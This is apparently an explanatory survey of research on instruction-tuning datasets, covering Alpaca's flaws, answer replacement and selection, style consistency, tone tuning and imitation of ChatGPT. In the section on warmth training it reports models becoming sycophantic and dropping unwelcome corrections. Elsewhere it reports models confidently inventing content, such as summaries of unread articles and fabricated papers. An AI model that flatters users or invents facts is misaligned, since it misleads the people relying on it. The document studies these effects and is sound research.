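Answers average 44 words in Alpaca, compared with 9 in P3 and 6 in Super-NaturalInstructions, in the versions of the datasets that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used. A model trained on Alpaca will therefore tend to write a few sentences where T0 would give a label or phrase. GPT-3's answers in Self-Instruct averaged 19 words, so changing the model and the prompt more than doubled the length.

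But text-davinci-003's habits only partly explain Alpaca's brevity. The Stanford group had told it to write fewer than 100 words, and the seed tasks in each prompt gave it a pattern to follow. Each request also allowed at most 3,072 tokens for up to 16 tasks, an average of 192 tokens for each instruction, input and answer together. Finding out how much of the brevity came from the prompt would require an experiment with the same model and no limit on length.

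The same teacher model can produce terse or wordy examples depending on its instructions, so knowing the teacher's name isn't enough to predict the defaults of a model trained on them.

### False answers, the demo and the licences

When asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city. It was the capital until 1974, when Dodoma replaced it, according to Taori and colleagues. They also published fluent misinformation that Alpaca had written about random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Both answers had the form Alpaca learned from its training data, and nothing in their style would show a reader that they were false.

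The Stanford group put a demo of Alpaca on a public website so that people could try it and report problems. They filtered harmful output with a tool from OpenAI and added a hidden statistical mark to the text so that others could often recognise it as Alpaca's. They later took the demo down because of its running costs and the filter's weaknesses. In the repository, they warn that they have not trained Alpaca to be safe or harmless.

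For privacy reasons, Dubois and colleagues couldn't publish the requests people had typed into the demo, but they used them as a guide when choosing the 805 instructions for their test. Models ranked in nearly the same order on the public test as on the demo requests.

Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing ones, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. They could not publish the finished model because it was a modified copy of LLaMA. According to the European Open Source AI Index, they instead released the difference between Alpaca's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and LLaMA's. *Stanford Alpaca* (2023), the project's repository by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, includes a script that rebuilds Alpaca for anyone who already has LLaMA.

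The dataset's terms were less clear. Stanford's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, a datasheet released with the examples, lists an open licence that permits commercial use and lists no third-party restrictions, but it also prohibits commercial uses that compete with OpenAI. Stanford later put the data under a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC 4.0.

### Errors in the examples

Liu, Tao and colleagues carried out the largest of the early audits. They drew 6,000 examples at random, and 17 professional language experts went through them. The work took 129 person-days. The experts first set aside 1,088 examples they considered unsuitable for editing. In 41.7% of these, the key part of the input was missing or unusable. For example, one instruction is to write a title for an article, but the input is only "[Link to an article]". Another 6.5% needed images, sound or video, such as a request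 to list the products in a missing photo.

Together, these two groups make up about 9% of the sample. If the rest of the dataset is similar, Alpaca contains around 4,500 examples that nobody could answer properly from the text alone. Stanford's filter misses many of them because it checks only the instruction for unsuitable words, not the input, and because "photo" is not on its list.

The experts then edited 46.8% of the remaining examples, mostly to improve style or completeness. Liu and colleagues used a demanding standard that included warmth, detail and rich context, so an edit did not necessarily mean that an answer was false. Of the 2,301 edited answers, 43.7% mainly needed more explanation or a wider range of points, and 23.3% mainly needed a better layout or tone. Only 6.7% mainly needed a correction to a calculation, a fact or a piece of common sense, which is about 3% of the examples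 the experts reviewed at this stage. Some factual errors may also be among the 24.5% that needed rewriting for other reasons, such as relevance or logic.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for clear errors instead. They took 300 examples that volunteers in the AlpacaDataCleaned project had removed or changed, and paired each with a similar one from the cleaned data. Three researchers then discussed every pair and agreed that 146 examples had a definite error.

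| Main error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stray text, such as a leftover "no input" note or a repeated instruction | 77 |
| Need for images, web pages or other material the model can't use | 29 |
| Wrong facts or arithmetic | 14 |
| Wrong or missing output, or output that ignores the instruction | 13 |
| Too little information to complete the task | 13 |

These figures show the kinds of error in Alpaca but not how common they are in the full dataset, because the volunteers had chosen the examples because they were faulty. Several errors are easy to trace to the generation script. It clears the input field only when the model writes one exact placeholder, so any other way of writing "no input" stays in the data. It also stops the model at the characters "20.", which normally introduce the twentieth task. If an answer ended with "in 2020.", the script could cut it off at "in 20".

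The unanswerable examples could affect a model's defaults more than the stray text does. One example has an instruction to summarize a *New York Times* article, with a web address as the input. Text-davinci-003 could not open the page but wrote a summary anyway. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for missing information in such cases instead of making it up. Training on this example instead rewards a model for confidently summarizing something it hasn't read. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that models sometimes pick up errors directly from their instruction data, though nobody has shown how much of Alpaca's tendency to invent things comes from these examples.

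Other groups have since filtered the dataset or replaced its answers, but Stanford had no plans to update its own version. The errors remain in that original file, though researchers who use it all train on the same examples.

### Alpaca's place in later research

Later researchers have used both the dataset and the method behind it. Hewitt and colleagues, for example, used Alpaca's instructions in their 2024 test of matching responses. *Task–Specificity Score* (2026) examines how much the instruction matters when a model learns from an example. Its method has a model write several other instructions for the same input, each calling for a different type of output, and uses a separate prompt when there is no input. Alpaca also contains examples with and without inputs, and about 60% have only an instruction and an answer.

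*Evolution without Large Models* (2025) reuses Stanford's generation prompt almost word for word, including the request for 20 varied tasks and the limit of 100 words per answer. That limit suited a small budget in March 2023. If it is kept when the prompt is copied today, a model trained on the resulting data is likely to give short answers, even if the model that generated the data would normally write much longer ones.

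## Keeping the questions and changing the answers

When OpenAI compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0 data, both the instructions and the answers differed, so either could explain the result. Alpaca's 52,000 instructions were public, so researchers could isolate the effect of the answers by having another model answer the same instructions, then training the same base model on each set of answers.

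### GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions

Within weeks of Alpaca's release, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) kept its instructions and replaced the answers in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*. They put each instruction into Alpaca's template, sent it to GPT-4 and kept one answer of at most 512 tokens. Other researchers call the result GPT4-Alpaca. The prompt that text-davinci-003 received for the original answers set a limit of 100 words, which GPT-4's prompt did not include. Some of the extra length in the new answers may therefore come from the change in prompt rather than from GPT-4 itself.

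In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on each dataset and gave both models the same tests.

| LLaMA 13B | Untuned | Alpaca's answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean training answer (tokens) | – | 64.6 | 161.8 |
| Win rate against text-davinci-003 (%) | – | 21.9 | 63.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions (% correct) | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| GSM, school mathematics (% correct) | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
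| Codex-Eval, programming (% solved within ten attempts) | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| TyDiQA, questions in 11 languages (word overlap) | 43.2 | 31.1 | 23.5 |

The win rate nearly triples while the MMLU score rises by less than two points, roughly as one would expect if the new answers mainly changed how the model writes. But the mathematics and programming scores rise by about seven points each, so the change isn't only in style. GPT-4 was a stronger model than text-davinci-003, and its answers were probably more accurate as well as longer and better laid out. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

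The fall on TyDiQA may be an effect of style, because the test, like DROP, measures word overlap with a short reference answer. Peng and colleagues saw this effect on another test scored by word overlap, where Alpaca scored higher on average than both GPT-4 and the model trained on GPT-4's answers. When the reference was short, GPT-4 and the model trained on its answers could give the right answer but added conversational words.

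GPT-4 was also the judge behind the 63.1%, and model judges tend to favour long answers. Win rates depend heavily on the judging set-up, and Dubois and colleagues had recorded 44% for a smaller model trained on only part of Alpaca. Peng and colleagues also had crowd workers compare two versions of LLaMA 7B on 252 instructions. The workers found the version trained on GPT-4's answers more helpful 54% of the time and Alpaca more helpful 20% of the time. On honesty and harmlessness, they most often judged the two tied, with Alpaca slightly ahead in the remaining comparisons.

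### Choosing among Alpaca's own answers

Selecting from the existing answers avoids the problem of introducing a new teacher model, since text-davinci-003 wrote all the remaining answers. But it also changes the set of questions, because discarding an answer removes its question too.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18% of the dataset, and trained LLaMA on them with Alpaca's training settings. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to Alpaca on all four sets of test instructions. In a smaller human test of the 13B models, three people judged 160 pairs of answers and decided by majority vote. AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

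A model trained on 9,000 random examples did worse than AlpaGasus, so the gain doesn't come simply from training on less data. Training on the 9,000 selected examples also worked better than training on 3,000 or 6,000 of them. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, which let in 39,000 examples, the model was only about as good as the original Alpaca.

GPT-4 and the human raters preferred the model trained on the selected examples, but it did slightly worse on MMLU's exam questions than the model trained on all the data. The 7B model scored 40.9% on MMLU with all the data, 38.8% with the selected examples and 36.9% with random ones. On each of the other three benchmarks, the selected examples gave a higher score than all the data, by less than one point.

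The selection also changed the mix of requests. It removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset, and Chen and colleagues say this is why AlpaGasus had no advantage on programming requests. That explanation is uncertain, because AlpaGasus scored no lower than Alpaca on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Still, any filter that keeps or removes whole examples can change the mix of requests.

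A much cruder rule also worked. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest. It also won 46.3% of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 curated examples and lost 28.3%.

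The two rules pick almost entirely different examples. Most of the 1,000 longest answers had a quality score of 3.5, well below AlpaGasus's threshold. Either length reflects something useful that the quality score doesn't measure, or the judge simply rates long answers higher.

### Whether length stands for quality

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks to rule out the judge's bias toward longer answers. The simplest was to use PaLM 2 as a second judge. Its judgments agreed with GPT-4's, though it may well have the same bias.

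They also made the competing models write more. In one test, they blocked the end-of-turn token until an answer had reached 150 tokens, and both judges still preferred the model trained on long answers. This test is weak because a model that has finished its answer but can't stop will produce filler. In a better test, they prompted a Mistral 7B model trained on all of Alpaca to write a set number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens on average, compared with 184 for the model trained on the longest examples. The judges still preferred the second model's slightly shorter answers.

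The clearest support came from human raters, who were told to ignore length. They preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. People can't fully ignore length on request, but the margin is large enough that it's hard to attribute the whole result to the bias of model judges.

The size of the gain from selection looks different on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B.

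| Training data | Mean length of the model's answers (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 2.74% |
| 1,000 highest-scoring examples | 745 | 2.69% |
| 1,000 longest examples | 1,810 | 3.16% |
| The same 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,732 | 6.00% |

Training on the longest examples tripled the length of the model's answers but raised its win rate against a strong opponent by only 0.42 points, or about three more wins on the test's 805 instructions. Training on the rewritten answers nearly doubled the win rate and made the model's answers slightly shorter.

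This last comparison is the most useful because it keeps the 1,000 questions and changes only the answers. For each question, GPT-3.5 Turbo first explained what was wrong with the answer, then wrote a better one "while preserving the same content". The prompt suggested adjusting the level of detail or adding bullet points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also prompted to consider accuracy, so it may have corrected mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often it did.

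Choosing the longest answers probably worked for Alpaca because many of its answers are only a few words long, and a long answer is more likely to explain something. In Evol-Instruct, a machine-written dataset that Zhao and colleagues consider better than Alpaca, training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples gave a slightly better result on AlpacaEval 2.0 (4.32%) than training on the 1,000 longest (4.09%). LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the longest ones in Alpaca, yet the model trained on LIMA lost to the one trained on those Alpaca answers.

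### Consistency of style across a dataset

All these comparisons treat style as a property of individual answers. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) asked whether it also matters that the answers in a dataset resemble one another. They divided style into two parts.

*Linguistic form* is how an answer presents its content, including linking words, sentence structure, punctuation and layout, such as headings and bullet points. *Instructional surprisal* is how unexpected the content is, given the instruction. When asked for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5 Turbo reliably offers merge sort or quicksort, whereas a person might suggest Stooge sort, a famously slow one. Li and colleagues treat surprisal as part of style because the choice of a usual or unusual answer is also a habit of the writer.

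They estimate surprisal with *perplexity*:

PPL(y | x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(y_j | x, y_1 ... y_{j−1}))

Here x is the instruction, y is a response of n tokens, and p is the probability that a language model gives each token, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. The sum is the same as in the training loss, divided by n. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Li and colleagues look at how much perplexity varies between examples, so a dataset of answers that are all equally surprising would still count as consistent.

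To vary the two parts separately, they took instructions from LIMA and prepared three kinds of answer. The first was the original, written by a person. For the second, a chat model rewrote the human answer, changing its form but keeping its meaning. For the third, the chat model answered the instruction directly, without seeing the human answer. After removing examples whose rewritten answers differed too much in surprisal from the originals, they had 407 instructions. They trained Llama 3 8B on each version and measured its length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model.

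| Answers to the same 407 instructions | Spread in word variety | Spread in perplexity | Helpfulness / correctness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20.49 | 1.53 | 3.86 / 4.14 | 1.93% |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.43 | 1.52 | 3.79 / 4.00 | 3.64% |
| Direct from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.06 | 0.64 | 3.91 / 4.16 | 5.67% |
| Direct from Llama 2 13B Chat | 14.22 | 0.38 | 3.29 / 3.48 | 6.22% |

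The spreads are standard deviations, so lower figures mean more consistent answers. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness and correctness of a sample from each set. Rewriting left the spread in perplexity almost unchanged and slightly lowered the quality ratings, yet the win rate nearly doubled. Direct answers, whose content was also more uniform, raised the win rate further. Training on even the weaker Llama 2 answers produced a model that the judge rated well.

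In programming, where tests show whether the code works, poor answers did more harm. Direct answers from Llama 2 13B Chat were consistent but were rated only 1.85 for helpfulness, compared with 3.29 for human answers. A model trained on the Llama answers solved 26.4% of problems at the first attempt, about the same as one trained on human answers (26.6%). A model trained on direct answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 31.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that consistency helps when datasets are of similar quality but can't make up for bad answers.

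The first half of that conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. When a chat model rewrites answers by many different people, the answers become more alike and also sound more like a chat assistant. The judge was a chat model, Llama 3 70B, and may have been biased towards that style. A cleaner test would compare one assistant style with an even mix of several equally good ones.

The same doubt applies to SCAR, the selection tool the paper is named after. Li and colleagues trained it to rank direct answers highest, then rewritten ones, then human ones, provided that the quality was high enough. When they used it to choose 5,000 examples from a mixture of 320,000, OLMo 7B's win rate rose from 3.86% to 5.64%. SCAR selects for resemblance to a chat model as well as for consistency, so the gain could come from either.

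SCAR does suggest another reading of Zhao and colleagues' result. Picking the longest answers worked about as well as SCAR on a mixture of machine-written datasets, and Li and colleagues think this is because most of the long answers came from one source with one style. Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers may likewise be more uniform than the rest. SCAR would probably help less on Alpaca, since it brought only small gains when a single model had written all the answers.

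### How few examples can change a tone

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, studied one feature of style, whether answers sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rephrased each answer in a conversational tone without changing its content. One answer began "The pool was shut down in 1967" before rephrasing and "Well, the pool closed down in 1967" after.

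An answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading ease formula, which is based on sentence and word length. With 100 training examples, the share of conversational answers rose from 29.4% to 90.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 45.6% to 90.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Llama 3.2 1B was less reliable. The paper reports over 90% for most configurations, but in its detailed results, only 3 of this model's 18 settings passed 90% with 100 examples. All three used the highest learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, and stored the base model's weights at reduced precision. At full precision, the figure was between 36% and 51%. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 32 allow only about 20 updates, so it makes sense that the size of each update mattered. With 1,000 examples, 11 of the 18 settings passed 90%.

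All of these models had already gone through instruction tuning. They could answer a question and stop when the answer was complete, and the 100 examples only had to change an existing tone. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many examples a base model would need to acquire a default. The system prompt for the tuned models also asked for a conversational tone, so the training partly taught them to follow a request they had been following badly.

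To check that the content was still intact, Marquardt and Brule compared the models' answers with the expected ones using embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. The similarity rose slightly after training. This check would detect an off-topic answer but could easily miss a wrong date. The result would be worth replicating independently, because their sponsor, Restack, sells software for deploying tuned models.

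### When a change of tone changes the facts

Stricter tests show that training on answers rewritten only for tone can also reduce a model's accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot answer rewritten to be warmer while keeping its content the same. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a dataset of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages. The researchers trained five models on it, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, that had already been instruction-tuned.

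The warm models gave more wrong answers on every test. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, their error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to give correct answers that the user would not welcome.

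Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and neutral. The change in these models' error rates ranged from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 3. This control makes the study convincing because it shows that neither the questions nor the extra training caused the warm models' additional errors. The warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

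It is unclear whether the rewriting changed only the tone. A warmer version of "No, that's wrong" may be "I can see why you'd think that", which drops the correction. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. They also suggest that warm language in human writing tends to come with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn that reluctance.

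### Keeping the style and removing unknown facts

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) kept the structure and style of 3,468 answers from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers, but removed facts that the base model hadn't learnt. The idea is that training a model on such facts teaches it to state things it can't support.

The Recall Rewrite method has GPT-5 mini split each answer into separate claims and write five questions about each factual one. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two of the questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. This process kept about 87% of all claims.

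Becker and colleagues tested the trained models by asking them for biographies of 500 people. The table also includes UNIT-cut, an earlier method that removes claims that the base model gives a low probability.

| Training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
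| Unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Removing about an eighth of the claims turned a model that almost always answered into one that declined half the time. Most of these refusals were sensible, since nearly all of them concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. But the training data now contained some refusals, so the model may have learnt to refuse by copying them rather than because the unfamiliar facts were gone. The UNIT-cut result is easier to interpret. That model refused no more often than the original and stated almost exactly as many supported claims, while its unsupported claims fell by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100.

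## ShareGPT conversations and the imitation of ChatGPT

By early 2023, people had posted tens of thousands of their ChatGPT conversations on a website called ShareGPT. These gave developers a ready supply of *conversational data* for training assistants, with requests from real users, often over several turns, and answers from ChatGPT. The answers were also imitation data, so researchers could study how much of ChatGPT a smaller model would pick up by learning to reproduce them.

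### Vicuna and the 90% figure

In March 2023, a team from UC Berkeley and four other universities trained LLaMA on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations and called the result Vicuna. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), explains how the team adapted Alpaca's training code to long chats. They raised the maximum example length from 512 tokens to 2,048, split longer conversations into pieces, and computed the loss on all of the chatbot's turns but none of the user's. They also converted the web pages back into formatted text, which kept ChatGPT's headings and lists in the training data. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. The team released the model but not the conversations.

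The announcement's title credits Vicuna with 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, including role play, rough estimation and programming. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer alongside another model's and scored both out of 10.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
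| Bard, Google's chatbot | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693, but that doesn't mean Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's ability. By the same arithmetic, untuned LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality, even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. LLaMA averaged over six points out of ten, so a good model could average less than four points more than a poor one. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model it was compared with, which suggests that GPT-4 mostly scored the two answers relative to each other instead of against a fixed standard.

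GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, which is a more useful figure. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

### The False Promise experiment

Claims like this one led many people in the technology industry to think open models had nearly caught up with commercial ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested that belief by training their own imitations of ChatGPT and measuring style and ability separately.

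The main dataset in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. The requests were varied. Measured by word overlap, the average request was only 8% similar to its closest match in the dataset, compared with 61% in a similar-sized sample of Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers trained three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

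About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

The 70% includes ties, so it doesn't mean workers preferred the imitation 70% of the time. Two equally good models would also reach 70% if workers called 40% of the pairs a tie and split the rest evenly. The prompts also favoured the imitation model, because Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming requests, which crowd workers couldn't judge reliably. Even so, the result looked like near parity, which surprised the researchers.

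### What the models copied

To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared two sets of ChatGPT answers to those prompts with each other. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, this comparison gives a rough upper limit on how closely any imitation can match its style.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
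|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The model matched ChatGPT's authoritative tone first, after 20 million tokens, when its use of lists was still catching up. After 150 million tokens, it had closed 97% of the gap with ChatGPT on lists but only 77% on word overlap. This is consistent with the model having learnt the form of ChatGPT's answers better than their content, since word overlap depends partly on saying the same things.

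In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for reinforcement learning. Both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. It claimed, for instance, that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the basic algorithm has no critic. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to prefer either answer.

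### What the benchmarks measured

Gudibande and colleagues tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions whose answers can be found in Wikipedia. For comparison, they made a second, narrow dataset by giving ChatGPT ten question–answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set and having it write 6,000 similar ones.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
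| Broad imitation (ShareGPT-Mix) | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation (6,000 similar questions) | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made both models worse, while narrow imitation closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT.

The fall from 20 to 15 may partly reflect the format of the answers rather than lost knowledge, as on other tests that penalise fuller answers. This test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. ShareGPT-Mix trains a model to write full sentences, whereas the prompt for the narrow data specified answers of "just a few words". Gudibande and colleagues attribute such falls to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. They describe the test as including three worked examples in one place and none in another, and without examples the format problem would be worse.

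The same reasoning applies to the rise from 20 to 27. Six thousand questions can't cover many of the facts in the test, so most of the extra correct answers probably came from knowledge LLaMA already had. Narrow imitation taught the model to give that knowledge in the required form. Gudibande and colleagues similarly see fine-tuning in general as a light method of getting a model to extract what it learnt in pretraining.

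Format is a weaker explanation for the results on the other two benchmarks, MMLU's multiple-choice exams and HumanEval's programming problems, which are scored by running tests on the model's code. Broad imitation didn't improve on the base model there either, regardless of the amount of data, but switching to a larger base model did raise scores. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

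### Long answers and made-up detail

A model that copies the form of ChatGPT's answers must also produce content to fill it. If it has learnt to give five points but has information for only two, the most probable continuation after the second is still a third point.

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tested this with LIMA's long, detailed answers, most of which people had written. After training on these, Llama 2 7B often began an answer correctly and then invented material to extend it. Asked what major works Einstein produced after 1915, the model listed a real paper on general relativity, then invented ones such as "On the Quantum Theory of the Tritium Atom". The researchers then had GPT-4 shorten every training answer to what was helpful and factual, and trained a second model on the short versions. Four experts compared the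 two models' answers.

| Experts' judgement | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, long answer more detailed and preferred | 11.5% |
| Both accurate, with different information | 16.5% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
| Long answer added false facts to extend itself, short one didn't | 32.5% |
| Long answer wrong on the main facts, short one not | 18% |

In about half of the cases, only the model trained on long answers made things up. This supports the explanation, but the study's design is biased towards that explanation because none of the five categories covers cases where the short answer is wrong and the long one is right. The 32.5% figure is the most convincing because it concerns errors in the added material.

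Ghosh and colleagues also found that models gave wrong answers containing details from their training data. One model gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English. The phrase is a nickname for Spokane, Washington, and the training example it came from mentions the world's largest basketball tournament. Experts examined 1,000 invented phrases from models trained by updating all their weights, and traced 87% to training examples on a related idea. For models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, they traced 13.9% of 500 phrases. Tracing a phrase involves judgement, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very large. LoRA mainly changed how sentences began, and more of the content came from the base model.

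### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Imitation carries another risk even when every training answer is true. ChatGPT's answers can include facts that LLaMA hasn't learned, and training on those answers trains LLaMA to state facts it lacks. Several researchers suspected that this teaches a model to guess, and Gudibande and colleagues suggested that it might be better not to imitate a stronger model at all.

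In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions. They prompted it with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled its answers many times. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

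The model learnt the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learnt few of them. After 50 passes it had learnt them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learnt to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts, learning all of them raises U from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by about 4 points. The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts, whose accuracy on facts the base model had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

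Few assistants are trained for 50 passes over their data (Alpaca had three and the ShareGPT-Mix models had one), so this experiment probably overstates the damage from ordinary instruction tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with real instruction data in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on a set of facts fell by 2.6 points, a modest loss that the win rate alone would not reveal. Its final accuracy was 7.4 points below the highest that any of their training runs reached.

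### Guessing or forgetting

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. The other is that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar way.

Kaplan and colleagues found strong evidence of overwriting. They taught a model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With codes, it fell by 4 points at most, even though the model learnt those facts just as completely. If the model had only picked up a habit of guessing, the damage should have been similar in both cases. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the output of an earlier version of the model reduced the fall in their main experiment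 from about 15 points to about 2.

This explains why a model gets questions wrong that it used to get right, but not how it responds to questions it could never answer. There is good evidence that those responses are a learnt habit. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar question but can still lower its loss by learning what such responses usually look like. It then makes the same sort of blind guess about new unfamiliar questions.

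They tested this on multiple-choice exams by changing the training answers to unfamiliar questions so that half were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers drifted towards B and C, while on familiar ones it still favoured the right letter. In a second test, on trivia questions, they changed the training answer to "I don't know" whenever the question was unfamiliar. The model then gave this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

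Given that result, the Recall Rewrite model may have declined half of its biographies only because its training data contained some refusals. In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues gave every version of the data the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied only the share of factual claims that the base model had learned.

| Share of known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Share of claims supported |
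|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Copying refusals can't explain the difference, because all three models were trained on the same number of refusals. Kang and colleagues' explanation fits well, since the first version usually paired unfamiliar material with a refusal, while the other two mostly paired it with a confident answer. However, the versions also differed in the number of claims per answer, and Becker and colleagues ran this test on only one base model. Still, training with half of the claims unknown did about as much harm as training with all of them unknown.

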